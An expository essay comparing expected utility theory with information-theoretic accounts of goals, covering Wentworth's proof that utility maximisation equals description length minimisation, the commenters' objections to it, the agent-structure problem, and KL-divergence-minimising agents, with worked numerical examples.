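# Information-theoretic accounts of goal-directed behaviour and whether they can replace expected utility

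## Expected utility, code length and what "replacing" utility could mean

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent, which may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine, assigns a number to every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest average number. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use this as their default model of goal pursuit. Several research programmes instead describe goal pursuit using information theory, the mathematics of codes and uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. In these accounts an agent makes the world easier to compress, brings it into line with a target probability distribution, minimises a "free energy" (a quantity with a name from physics), or keeps its options open. Some of these proposals are expected utility in other notation and others lead to different actions,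 but telling which are which requires exact definitions.

### Expected utility

A simple agent model has a set of actions, a world-model and a rule of choice. The world-model is a probability distribution over what happens given each action. Decision theorists use the word lottery for a probability distribution over outcomes when they treat it as something to choose, so to pick an action is to pick one of the lotteries that the world-model makes available. The rule of choice settles which one. In expected utility theory the rule needs one further ingredient, a utility function $U$ that gives each outcome $x$ a real number, and it selects the action $a$ with the largest value of

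$$EU(a)=\sum_x P(x\mid a)\,U(x).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which has utility 5. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and enjoys a dry, unencumbered walk if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

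If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to decide between lotteries, because the choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. With the first set of utilities, leaving the umbrella at home is better once the chance of dry weather exceeds one half. The second set lowers that threshold to one third, and the actual chance of 0.4 lies between the two.

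Replacing $U$ with $cU+b$, where $c$ is positive, doesn't change which action is best. Because the probabilities in each lottery sum to one, the expected utility of every action becomes $c$ times its old value plus $b$. With $c=3$ and $b=7$, the expected utilities of 5 and 4 in the umbrella example become 22 and 19. Adding $b$ shifts all the actions equally, and multiplying by $c$ scales the gaps between them without reversing any. The constant $b$ must be the same for every action, because a term that varies with the action can change the choice.

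Contemporary decision theorists mostly treat utility in this sense as a measure of preference, so it need not be pleasure or money, and the preferences can be entirely altruistic. But averaging utilities is a substantive assumption. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that a perfectly rational agent is indifferent between two actions with the same expected utility, however much the spread of their utilities differs. Such an agent also cannot gain by randomising. If the walker tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, the expected utility is 4.5, halfway between the two options and below the better one.

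Decision theorists also disagree about what "given each action" means. Evidential decision theorists read $P(x\mid a)$ as an ordinary conditional probability, while causal decision theorists count only what the action would bring about. The two readings recommend different actions in puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, based on a forecast of the agent's choice. Most of what follows works with either reading, since it takes a world-model as given and considers how to use it.

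### Codes and the cost of a wrong one

A binary code gives each symbol a string of 0s and 1s, called its codeword. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* encodes a source that emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The essay *Visual Information Theory* (2015) uses codewords of the same lengths for an imaginary man named Bob, who says only four words and says "dog" half the time. His wife Alice has the same vocabulary but prefers cats.

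| Word | Codeword | Length in bits | Bob's frequency | Alice's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| cat | 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| fish | 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| bird | 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

No codeword here is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a stream of digits into codewords without separators. This limits how many codewords can be short. If 10 stands for "cat", no other codeword can start with 10, which rules out a quarter of all possible strings. In general, a codeword of $L$ bits uses up a share $2^{-L}$ of the possible strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than one. The average message is shortest when each symbol's share equals its probability $p$, which gives the symbol a code length of $\log_2(1/p) = -\log_2 p$ bits.

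A probability distribution therefore determines a list of ideal codeword lengths, and a list of lengths that uses up the whole supply of codewords determines a distribution, in which a symbol with an $L$-bit codeword has probability $2^{-L}$. Information-theoretic accounts of goals rest on this correspondence because it lets a person express a preference for some outcomes over others by giving the preferred ones shorter codewords.

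Ideal code lengths are often not whole numbers of bits. An event with probability 0.71 has an ideal length of about half a bit, but a sender cannot transmit half a binary digit. The sender can still approach the ideal length on average by encoding many symbols as one block. For independent symbols in blocks of $N$, the average length per symbol under Shannon's method exceeds the ideal by less than $1/N$ of a bit.

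That ideal average is the entropy of the source. For Bob it is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per word, against 2 bits for a code that gives all four words the same length. Entropy measures unpredictability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls towards zero as the coin becomes more biased. The length $-\log_2 p$ of a single outcome is also called surprise, as in *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022), since improbable outcomes have long codewords.

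Suppose Alice borrows Bob's code. Her favourite word now takes 2 bits, and her average message is 1/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 2.25 bits long. This is a cross-entropy, the average code length of symbols from one distribution in a code built for another. With a code of her own Alice would need only 1.75 bits. The 0.5 bits she wastes are the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of her distribution from Bob's. If $P$ is the distribution that produces the symbols and $Q$ the one for which somebody built the code, the definitions are

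$$H(P)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)},\qquad H(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)},\qquad KL(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Since $\log_2(1/Q)$ equals $\log_2(1/P)$ plus $\log_2(P/Q)$, averaging both sides under $P$ gives the identity

$$H(P,Q)=H(P)+KL(P\,\|\,Q).$$

Cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence. When Alice uses Bob's code, her cross-entropy is 2.25 bits, made up of 1.75 bits of entropy and 0.5 bits of divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The order of the distributions matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When Bob uses Alice's code, he averages 2.375 bits, wasting 0.625. The divergence also has no upper limit. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives an example where a machine encodes a symbol with 1,000 bits but the language uses that symbol half the time, so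 the average is at least 500 bits per symbol.

The identity has different consequences for a predictor and for an agent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of training a language model. Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average surprise of human text under the model and equals a KL divergence plus the entropy of human writing. The model cannot affect the entropy of human writing, so lowering the cross-entropy and lowering the divergence are the same task. An agent's actions, by contrast, change the distribution $P$ of what happens, and with it the entropy, so an agent can lower the cross-entropy without lowering the divergence.

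### Policies and partial observation

Unlike the walker, who chooses once and knows the options, most agents act repeatedly and see only part of their situation. In a partially observed environment, the world is in some hidden state at each step. The agent receives an observation, a noisy and incomplete sign of that state, and then acts. The next state depends on the present state, the action and chance. A policy is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns its next action, or the probabilities of its next actions. The world-model must now describe both how states produce observations and how actions change states. Together with a policy, it assigns a probability to every complete history, so choosing a policy is again choosing a lottery, with histories as the outcomes. The agent also keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the present hidden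 state. At each step it projects the old belief forward through its model of change, then corrects the result using the new observation. The model may be wrong, as in Levine's example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a motorway as the destination.

Levine builds two kinds of agent on this common base. The utility maximiser adds a utility function over histories and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The active predictor, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, adds a goal distribution $g$ that gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. It chooses a policy using a score called expected free energy, which combines the average surprise of future observations under $g$ with a bonus for informative ones. The predictor also uses approximate beliefs from a family simple enough to compute with, whereas the utility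 maximiser updates its beliefs exactly.

### Four senses of "replacing"

An information-theoretic formula could replace expected utility in any of four senses. It could express the same choices in other terms, recommend different choices, have a better justification, or describe real systems better. An account may succeed in one sense and fail in the others, and each sense requires a different kind of evidence.

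Establishing that an information-theoretic account is a rewriting of expected utility takes a proof that shows how to turn any utility function into a code or a distribution, and back, so that both rules rank the available actions identically. Levine supplies such a translation for part of the active predictor's score. If the utility of a history is the sum of $\log g$ over its observations, minimising average surprise under $g$ is the same as maximising expected utility. The translation does not cover the bonus for information. A single decision problem on which the two rankings differ refutes a claim of full equivalence. The translation also has to be fixed in advance, because finding one afterwards is too easy. As Ortega and colleagues note, for any policy one can construct an objective that the policy optimises. A successful rewriting may make a problem easier to compute or give utility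 numbers a clearer meaning, but it cannot change what the agent does.

A rule recommends different choices from expected utility only if no utility function over the same outcomes reproduces its choices; otherwise, the disagreement is about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility divides the theory into a utility function, a probability function and the norm that an act is worth its expected utility, and sorts rivals by which of these they reject. A rule that ranks a coin toss between two actions above either action alone violates the norm, because the average of two numbers never exceeds both.

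Ortega and colleagues intend a replacement in this sense. They offer free energy, which is expected utility minus a cost of information, as "the replacement for the expected utility in decision making", and they motivate it with two situations in which they think perfect rationality is the wrong standard. One is the search for the longest straw in an enormous disordered heap, where measuring every straw is hopeless and the sensible course is to draw at random until a straw is long enough. In the other, from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, two boxes each hold 100 black and white balls, but the proportions are known only for the first. Most people prefer to bet on the first box whether the winning colour is black or white. No single set of probabilities supports both bets, because the first implies that black is less likely in the second box than in the first, and the second implies the same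 of white. L. J. Savage, who formulated the modern theory of subjective expected utility, made the same choices. These cases show that the rules disagree, but a utility theorist can reply that Savage made a mistake, so deciding which rule is right takes a further argument about what the agent ought to do.

Justification is a separate question, since two people may agree on every choice but give different reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three answers to the question of why anyone should maximise expected utility. Some regard the rule as basic, part of what it means to fit means to ends. Others argue that following it pays in the long run. Still others appeal to representation theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which shows that anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility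 function. An information-theoretic account would provide a better justification if it derived its rule from premises that are more plausible or that hold for more kinds of agent. Testing this would mean examining the premises and checking that the derivation is valid. Levine identifies one weakness in the classical picture, which assumes that agents can revise their beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of histories.

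Experiments can test whether an account describes real systems. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test of expected utility. People choose between \$1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of \$1 million and a 10% chance of \$5 million. For an expected-utility maximiser, both choices depend on whether 0.11 times the utility of \$1 million exceeds 0.10 times that of \$5 million plus 0.01 times that of nothing. Anyone who takes the certain million should therefore also take the 11% chance of \$1 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports a study by Slovic and Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects took the certain million and then the 10% chance of \$5 million.

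Choice data of this kind are evidence about whether people behave as if they maximised expected utility. A match with behaviour is not enough to establish the bolder claims that people have degrees of belief and desire which produce their choices, or that a brain or a program really computes a free energy. The failure of expected utility in Allais's test also doesn't favour information theory in particular, because decision theorists have built other models to accommodate the result. Weighted utility theory, for example, multiplies each term of the average by an extra weight for its outcome. An information-theoretic account has to predict choices better than these models, as well as better than expected utility.

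## Utility maximisation rewritten as shortening the description of the world

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed that an expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices as an agent that tries to make the world compressible by a particular code. For a world with finitely many states, his short proof converts any utility function into a code, and back again, without changing how any two actions compare. Wentworth hoped that the new form would be a better starting point for a theory of agents. Readers of his post on the forum LessWrong questioned whether compression adds anything to the original utility function.

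### Optimisation as hitting a small target

Wentworth started from the informal idea that optimising means pushing the world from a large set of possible states into a small one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had quantified this idea in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks the outcomes by preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the actual one, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. An agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. The score reflects how surprising such a good result would be without an optimiser.

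Yudkowsky relates his measure to physical entropy with the example of a switch whose unknown position decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty, and by the second law of thermodynamics one bit of entropy must go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch and not the photon, so entropy decreases in the part of the world that matters to them. If there were nowhere to put the entropy that people didn't care about, the second law would make optimisation impossible.

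*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation without a separate optimiser. An "optimising system" is a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. One example is a sealed chamber that holds builders, their food and their materials. If an intruder knocks down some walls at night, the builders put them back the next day, and the chamber still ends up with a house in it. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, though it withstands fewer kinds of disturbance. Flint uses this robustness as the test for optimisation, whereas Yudkowsky uses the improbability of the result.

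Wentworth introduces codes with the same house example, using a code built for a probability distribution under which a house almost certainly stands on the site. This code gives short codewords to states of the site that include a house and long ones to states with piles of lumber. The builders therefore shorten the site's description in this code when they turn the lumber into a house.

### From a utility function to a code

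Suppose that the world ends up in one of finitely many states $x$, with probability $P(x\mid a)$ if the agent takes action $a$. A target distribution $Q$ encodes a goal by giving the wanted states high probability. Wentworth calls it M2, and uses M1 for the distribution of what actually happens. The cross-entropy objective is the rule of choosing the action whose outcomes have the shortest average code length under the target:

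$$L(a)=\sum_x P(x\mid a)\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)}.$$

Going from a target distribution to a utility function works as in Levine's translation, with $u(x)=\log_2 Q(x)$. The other direction takes one more step, because the logarithms of an arbitrary utility function's would-be probabilities need not belong to a distribution that sums to one. Wentworth uses the freedom to rescale and shift utilities. He looks for numbers $\alpha>0$ and $\beta$ such that $\alpha u(x)+\beta$ is the natural logarithm of a probability. Exponentials are always positive, so the only remaining condition is that the probabilities sum to one, and a suitable $\beta$ ensures this. The result is

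$$Q(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x e^{\alpha u(x)}.$$

Putting this distribution into the formula for $L$ gives

$$L(a)=\log_2 Z-\frac{\alpha}{\ln 2}\,EU(a).$$

The first term is the same for every action, and the second is expected utility times a negative constant. The action with the shortest average description therefore has the highest expected utility, and two actions tie on one measure exactly when they tie on the other.

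Take three states with utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let $\alpha=\ln 2$, so that each extra unit of utility doubles a state's probability.

| State | Utility | $e^{\alpha u}$ | Target probability | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 1 | 1/7 | 2.81 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| Best | 2 | 4 | 4/7 | 0.81 |

Each unit of utility shortens a state's codeword by one bit. An action that leads to the middle state for certain has an average code length of 1.81 bits. An even gamble between the worst and best states averages (2.81 + 0.81)/2, which is also 1.81 bits. Expected utility theory also ranks the two actions equally, since both have an expected utility of 1. If the chance of the best state rises to 0.6, the gamble's average code length falls to 1.61 bits and its expected utility rises to 1.2, so it is better than the certain action on both measures.

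The choice of $\alpha$ was arbitrary. With $\alpha=\ln 4$, each unit of utility multiplies the probability by four, the target becomes 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21, and the code lengths are 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits. The sure middle state still ties with the even gamble. A small $\alpha$ produces a nearly uniform target and a large one puts almost all the probability on the best state, but every positive $\alpha$ leads to the same choices. One utility function therefore corresponds to a family of target distributions, and an observer who sees only the agent's choices under the cross-entropy objective cannot tell which one the agent uses.

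### Entropy, divergence and the place of chance

Because cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence, Wentworth can divide the objective into two parts:

$$L(a)=H(P_a)+KL(P_a\,\|\,Q),$$

where $P_a$ is the distribution of states under action $a$. He reads the first part as an instruction to make the world more predictable, and the second as an instruction to make it look like the target. His post prints the two distributions in the divergence in reverse order, a slip that Leon Lang noticed in a later review. The order matters here. The reversed divergence is infinite for any action that rules out a state to which the target gives some probability, so it would be infinite for both the sure middle state and the even gamble.

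In the correct order, the sure middle state has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 1.81 bits, while the gamble has an entropy of 1 bit and a divergence of 0.81 bits. Both total 1.81 bits, but an agent that minimised only the divergence would take the gamble. "Make the world look like the target" is therefore a fair summary of expected utility only if every available action leaves the same entropy.

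One commenter argued that the split was unhelpful because an agent with complete control over the world would bring about the best state for certain. The entropy would then be zero, so the entropy term alone seemed to explain the agent's behaviour. Wentworth replied that the divergence determines which state the agent picks. In the three-state example, making any one of the states certain gives zero entropy, so only the divergences of 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits distinguish the three options.

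Wentworth gives two reasons for treating entropy as fixed. Sometimes physics prevents an agent from reducing it. When it doesn't, one can redescribe the problem so that no action changes the entropy, by counting the sources of chance as part of the world. In his example, an agent can let either a coin or a die determine some variable. In the new description, the coin toss and the die roll both happen whatever the agent does, and both results are part of the state of the world. The agent chooses only which result the variable copies, so the entropy is always that of one coin toss and one die roll together. The new target distribution is uniform over the results of the coin and the die, so the agent has no preference about how they land.

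In the three-state example, the only source of chance is one fair coin. Suppose somebody tosses it even when the agent chooses the sure middle state, and the description of the world includes the result. The entropies and divergences, in bits, then change as follows.

| Action | Entropy without the coin | Divergence without the coin | Entropy with the coin | Divergence with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
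| Sure middle state | 0 | 1.81 | 1 | 1.81 |
| Even gamble | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.81 |

The divergences now tie, as the expected utilities do. In general, the divergence in the enlarged world equals the average code length in the original one. In the comments, Edouard Harris proposed another version, which Wentworth accepted as correct. Harris adds an independent variable that the target is neutral about. To keep the total entropy fixed, this variable has to be more random whenever the agent makes the original variable less random, much like the photon in Yudkowsky's example.

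The construction works, but it weakens the idea that the agent makes the world resemble a model. In the three-state example, the target gives the best state a probability of 4/7, yet an agent with full control still brings about that state every time. The divergence in the enlarged world never falls below 0.81 bits. No action can reduce it to zero, because it is an average of code lengths and even the shortest codeword has a positive length.

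### What the rewriting is said to gain

Wentworth thinks that the new form gives utility functions a built-in meaning, as models of what the world should look like. He also claims that it provides a unit, the bit. Utilities have no natural scale, so a gain in utility can be called large only in comparison with other gains under the same utility function. He suggests that a number of bits would be large or small without such a comparison.

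*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tests and rejects this claim. With base-2 logarithms, the average code length is a constant minus expected utility, so the extra bits that one action saves over another are its extra utility. Multiplying the utility function by ten also multiplies the bits saved by ten, although the preferences stay the same. In the three-state example, moving from the worst state to the best saves 2 bits with $\alpha=\ln 2$ and 4 bits with $\alpha=\ln 4$. Bits are therefore no better a unit than utility unless something outside the agent's preferences fixes $\alpha$.

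Yudkowsky's bits have a fixed scale because they come from counting outcomes, but they do not reflect the size of the gaps between utilities. With three equally weighted states, his measure gives the worst state 0 bits, the middle 0.58 and the best 1.58. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends the measure to actions by averaging over their outcomes. An even gamble between the worst and best states then scores 0.79 bits, more than the certain middle state. The gamble would still score higher if the middle state had a utility of 1.9, although the middle state would then have clearly higher expected utility. Wentworth's version reflects these gaps but has no fixed scale.

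Wentworth also claims as an advantage that the definition needs no separate optimiser. He defines one step of optimisation as a change in some adjustable part of the world that shortens the expected description, unless the description is already as short as it can be. Either a person or a physical process can make the change. The successive estimates in a program that computes the square root of two by repeated correction would count, given a code with shorter codewords for better estimates. Neither of the two distributions has to belong to the thing that does the optimising. Wentworth explained to a commenter that the first is an observer's model of the world and the second represents what the world is moving towards. He hoped this would suit the study of embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on and have no clear boundary with it.

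The definition is also neutral between causal and evidential decision theory, since the code can score $P(x\mid a)$ on either reading.

Both features are real, but neither depends on codes. An observer can also track the expected utility of a program's successive estimates without assuming that the program has beliefs, and expected utility works with either kind of world-model. The features come from Wentworth's decision to define optimisation from an observer's point of view. He also hoped that the rewriting might lead to information-theoretic versions of the coherence theorems, and that it would connect with the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A commenter identified Friston's "extrinsic value" as the same quantity.

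### Goals with no best outcome

Daniel Kokotajlo raised the mathematical objection that some utility functions have no upper limit. A person who values paperclips, or pleasure minus pain, may think that for every possible world there is a better one. But code lengths cannot fall below zero, and any target distribution has a most probable state, which gets the shortest codeword. A code therefore seems to imply a best possible world even when the utility function has none.

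Rohin Shah answered with the intuition that the more there is to gain in a world, the longer its initial description, so there is always enough room to shorten it. A world with room for only ten paperclips might take 100 bits to describe before anyone optimises it and 1 bit afterwards. A world with room for $10^{100}$ paperclips might take $10^{101}$ bits before and, again, 1 bit afterwards.

Wentworth gave a more exact answer. The problem arises when the exponentials of the utilities add up to infinity, which can happen even when utility is bounded, as when every whole number of paperclips has a utility of 1. Utilities that fall without limit cause no problem, because their exponentials shrink towards zero. If each accident lowers utility by 1, for example, the target with $\alpha=\ln 2$ gives zero, one, two and more accidents probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and codewords of 1,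 2, 3 and more bits.

Wentworth caps the range of utilities and then lets the cap grow. Let utility be the number of paperclips, from 0 up to $n-1$, with $\alpha=\ln 2$ again. The exponentials sum to $2^n-1$, so a world with $x$ paperclips takes $\log_2(2^n-1)-x$ bits, which is very nearly $n-x$. As $n$ grows, every description lengthens by the same amount, without limit, and one more paperclip still saves one bit. He therefore drops the growing term and keeps only the differences in length. A set of weights that sums to infinity is called an improper distribution, which Bayesian statisticians have long used with care.

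This preserves all comparisons between finite lotteries, but it no longer involves a code. After the subtraction, the "length" of a world with $x$ paperclips is $-x$, the utility function with its sign reversed. If every extra paperclip shortened the codeword, infinitely many worlds would need codewords shorter than the one for a world without paperclips, but only finitely many such strings exist. Another commenter, Sonata Green, reached the same conclusion by noting that a sequence of whole-number lengths cannot keep decreasing forever. The equivalence with description length is therefore exact for finitely many states and for some infinite sets of states, but only metaphorical for a goal without an upper limit.

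### An agent that likes most of what could happen

The commenter localdeity asked about an agent that is easy to please. Suppose the world has $2^{100}$ possible states, so specifying one takes 100 bits. The agent hates $2^{98}$ of them, chosen at random, and likes the other three quarters equally. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits. Optimising the world for this agent therefore saves less than half a bit, and in practice an engineer would still use 100. The commenter thought it seemed misleading to equate optimisation with compression when the compression could be so slight and have no fixed relation to the gain in utility.

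Wentworth called this a feature, because an agent with so large a target is easy to satisfy without taking much from anyone else, which matters when agents bargain. But the 0.42-bit saving he was defending comes from Yudkowsky's measure, the logarithm of the share of states that are good enough. The code built from a utility function gives different savings, depending on $\alpha$. With utilities of 0 and 1 and $\alpha=\ln 2$, replacing a random state with a liked one raises expected utility from 0.75 to 1 and shortens the average description by 0.25 bits. With an $\alpha$ twenty times as large, the saving is 5 bits. The target is the same size in both cases, so the length of a description in this code does not measure how demanding a goal is.

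In a later exchange about effort, localdeity imagined a wall with ten rows of ten pigeonholes, and ten heavy rocks to put in them. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. Each goal picks out a single arrangement, so both narrow down the possibilities equally, but filling the top row takes more work. Wentworth replied that work matters because energy is limited, and the extra energy spent on lifting rocks could have shortened the description of some other part of the world. His critic answered that spending energy can increase the number of possible states overall. A charged battery has few possible internal states compared with the waste heat it turns into, so using its energy to rotate a single huge stone die has this effect. The same energy could instead set 1,000 small dice, which would narrow down the possibilities far more.

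Wentworth is right that if an agent cares about other uses of energy, a complete decision problem should include them in the agent's world-model. But this doesn't support the idea that counting possibilities measures difficulty. The difficulty of a goal depends on which actions are available and what else they affect, and the utility function contains neither.

### Goals that make the world more varied

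Some goals seem to require the opposite of compression. Sonata Green imagined someone who wants a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible. There are more ways to arrange many holes than few, so each new hole seems to make the wall harder to describe. Wentworth answered that one could use a code that gives smooth walls even longer codewords.

Suppose there is one smooth wall and 1,024 equally good walls with holes, each worth one unit of utility more than the smooth one. With $\alpha=\ln 2$, the codeword for the smooth wall is about 11 bits long, and the codeword for each wall with holes is about 10 bits. If a builder replaces the smooth wall with a random choice from the 1,024, the entropy rises from 0 to 10 bits, but the average code length falls from about 11 bits to 10. The world has become less predictable but more "compressible", because the smooth wall was less probable under the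 target than any of the walls with holes.

The commenter tailcalled described a similar case from computing. An engineer improves a slow algorithm on a busy server, and the server uses the freed capacity for various unknown tasks, so its memory contains more varied data than before. Wentworth replied that the description need only cover what the engineer was optimising, here the running time. This is a reasonable setup, but it requires knowing the goal before deciding which part of the world should become compressible.

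### Which kind of compression this is

All these replies rely on the freedom to build the code from the utility function, so whatever the agent wants has a short codeword by construction. "Compressible" then means "preferred", which places no limit on what an agent could want. This is unavoidable in a result that covers every utility function, but it means the result cannot explain why agents have the goals they do or predict that they will make their surroundings simpler.

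Kolmogorov complexity, a different notion of description length, would make such a prediction. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, and an agent's wishes do not affect it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* favoured it as a basis for measuring optimisation, arguing that an ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water whatever anyone believes. An agent that minimised Kolmogorov complexity would freeze the water and smooth the wall. But a person who wants liquid water can also be an expected-utility maximiser, and in Wentworth's code for that person the liquid has the shorter description. The equivalence theorem is therefore false if "description length" means the length of the shortest program.

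Yudkowsky had suggested a way to use compression without dictating what agents want. He asks whether a message that first states a mind's goal and its power, and then uses them to describe what happens, is shorter in total than a message that describes events directly. If it isn't, viewing the system as an optimiser has no predictive benefit. The length of the goal itself now counts. Listing the $2^{98}$ states that localdeity's agent hates would take about $10^{30}$ bits if they follow no pattern, and knowing the list would save under half a bit on each later description of the world. A goal such as "there is a house on this site" takes a few words to state and rules out almost every arrangement of the materials. An observer using this test could discover that a supposed goal compresses nothing, which can never happen when the code is built to fit the goal.

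### The theorem about internal structure

The rewriting describes what a system does to the world and leaves open what goes on inside it. Wentworth intended it as groundwork for a theorem that would connect the two. Thomas Kwa stated the goal in a comment, which was to prove that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a relatively small set of their possible states very probably contains a world-model and a search process. He offered \$5,000 for the first full proof, or for a disproof together with a proof of a weaker version, with the bounty shrinking to nothing over roughly a year.

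*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) sets out what would count as a solution, and requires the steering to be robust. The search process must be a distinct part of the system that interacts with the rest only by taking in a problem or goal and returning a plan. The world-model must also be a distinct part, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search. Results that show only that a system behaves as if it had these parts do not count, and Wentworth includes the standard coherence theorems among them. His own equivalence would not count either, because any system that acts like a utility maximiser satisfies it, whatever its internal design.

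Flint proposed several counterexamples in the comments. A virus can make a whole population cough without modelling anything, and a computer with one automated exploit can take over many others. Another commenter replied that neither is robust, since immune systems adapt and engineers patch software. Flint's most serious case was a planning program that repeatedly samples possible world-models, weights each by how well it fits the data, and adjusts its plan slightly in response. Given enough time, it should reach the same plan as a program that first builds a model and then searches, but it never stores an overall model of the world. Flint suspected that an interesting theorem would have to be about efficiency, and would show that the most efficient such program separates modelling from planning.

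In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) reported that a team he led had neither a theorem nor a conjecture, because it had not yet defined most of the objects involved. One obstacle is the look-up table, a list that pairs every possible history of observations with an action. A large enough table can copy the behaviour of any agent without containing a model or a search. Altair suggested excluding tables by limiting the length of a policy's description, since with two possible observations per step, a table for 30 steps needs more than a billion rows. Here compression applies to the policy, and the hope is that a policy with a short enough description to be practical can perform well only if it has the structure of an agent.

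More recently, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to generalise to a range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. Their proof assumes a fully observable environment, whereas Wentworth had required hidden states. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, extended the result to partially observed environments that an experimenter can repeatedly reset. Both results concern what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour, and neither identifies a separate part of the agent that does the searching.

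*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much a policy reveals about the environment. If an environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, and all possible transition rules are equally likely beforehand, then seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward provides exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. For ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits, and a table listing the best action for each state holds all of them.

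## Matching a target distribution instead of scoring outcomes

An agent that minimises the average code length of what happens makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser, but one that minimises only the KL divergence from its target does not. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) treats the two rules as different ways to make "achieving a goal" precise. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) builds a general theory of agents on minimising KL divergence.

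The divergence objective is the rule of choosing the action whose outcome distribution $P_a$ has the smallest divergence from the target $Q$. Write $D(a)$ for this divergence. Since the average code length $L(a)$ is entropy plus divergence,

$$D(a)=L(a)-H(P_a).$$

An agent that minimises divergence therefore tries to shorten the description of the world while keeping the outcome as unpredictable as it can, whereas an agent that minimises code length gets no such credit for unpredictability. With a target built from a utility function, $Q(x)=e^{\alpha u(x)}/Z$, the divergence becomes

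$$D(a)=\log_2 Z-\frac{\alpha}{\ln 2}\,EU(a)-H(P_a).$$

Minimising it therefore means maximising expected utility plus an entropy bonus, with each bit of entropy worth $\ln 2/\alpha$ units of utility.

Millidge and colleagues construct their target from rewards in the same way, except that they write $e^{-r}$, which would make the outcome with the largest reward the least probable. Since they describe the largest reward as the most desired, they must mean $e^{r}$, which Hafner and colleagues use.

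### A bonus for chance

In the example with target probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, one bit of entropy is worth one unit of utility. The table compares six lotteries.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Code length | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst state for certain | 0 | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 |
| Middle state for certain | 1 | 1.81 | 0 | 1.81 |
| Best state for certain | 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
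| Even gamble, worst or best | 1 | 1.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Best with probability 0.8, otherwise worst | 1.6 | 1.21 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| The target distribution itself | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 |

The agent that minimises divergence prefers the even gamble to the sure middle state by one bit, although the two have equal expected utility. It is indifferent between the gamble and the certainty of the best state, and it would give up that certainty to take a one-in-five risk of the worst state. If it could bring about any lottery, it would choose the target itself and end up in the worst state one time in seven.

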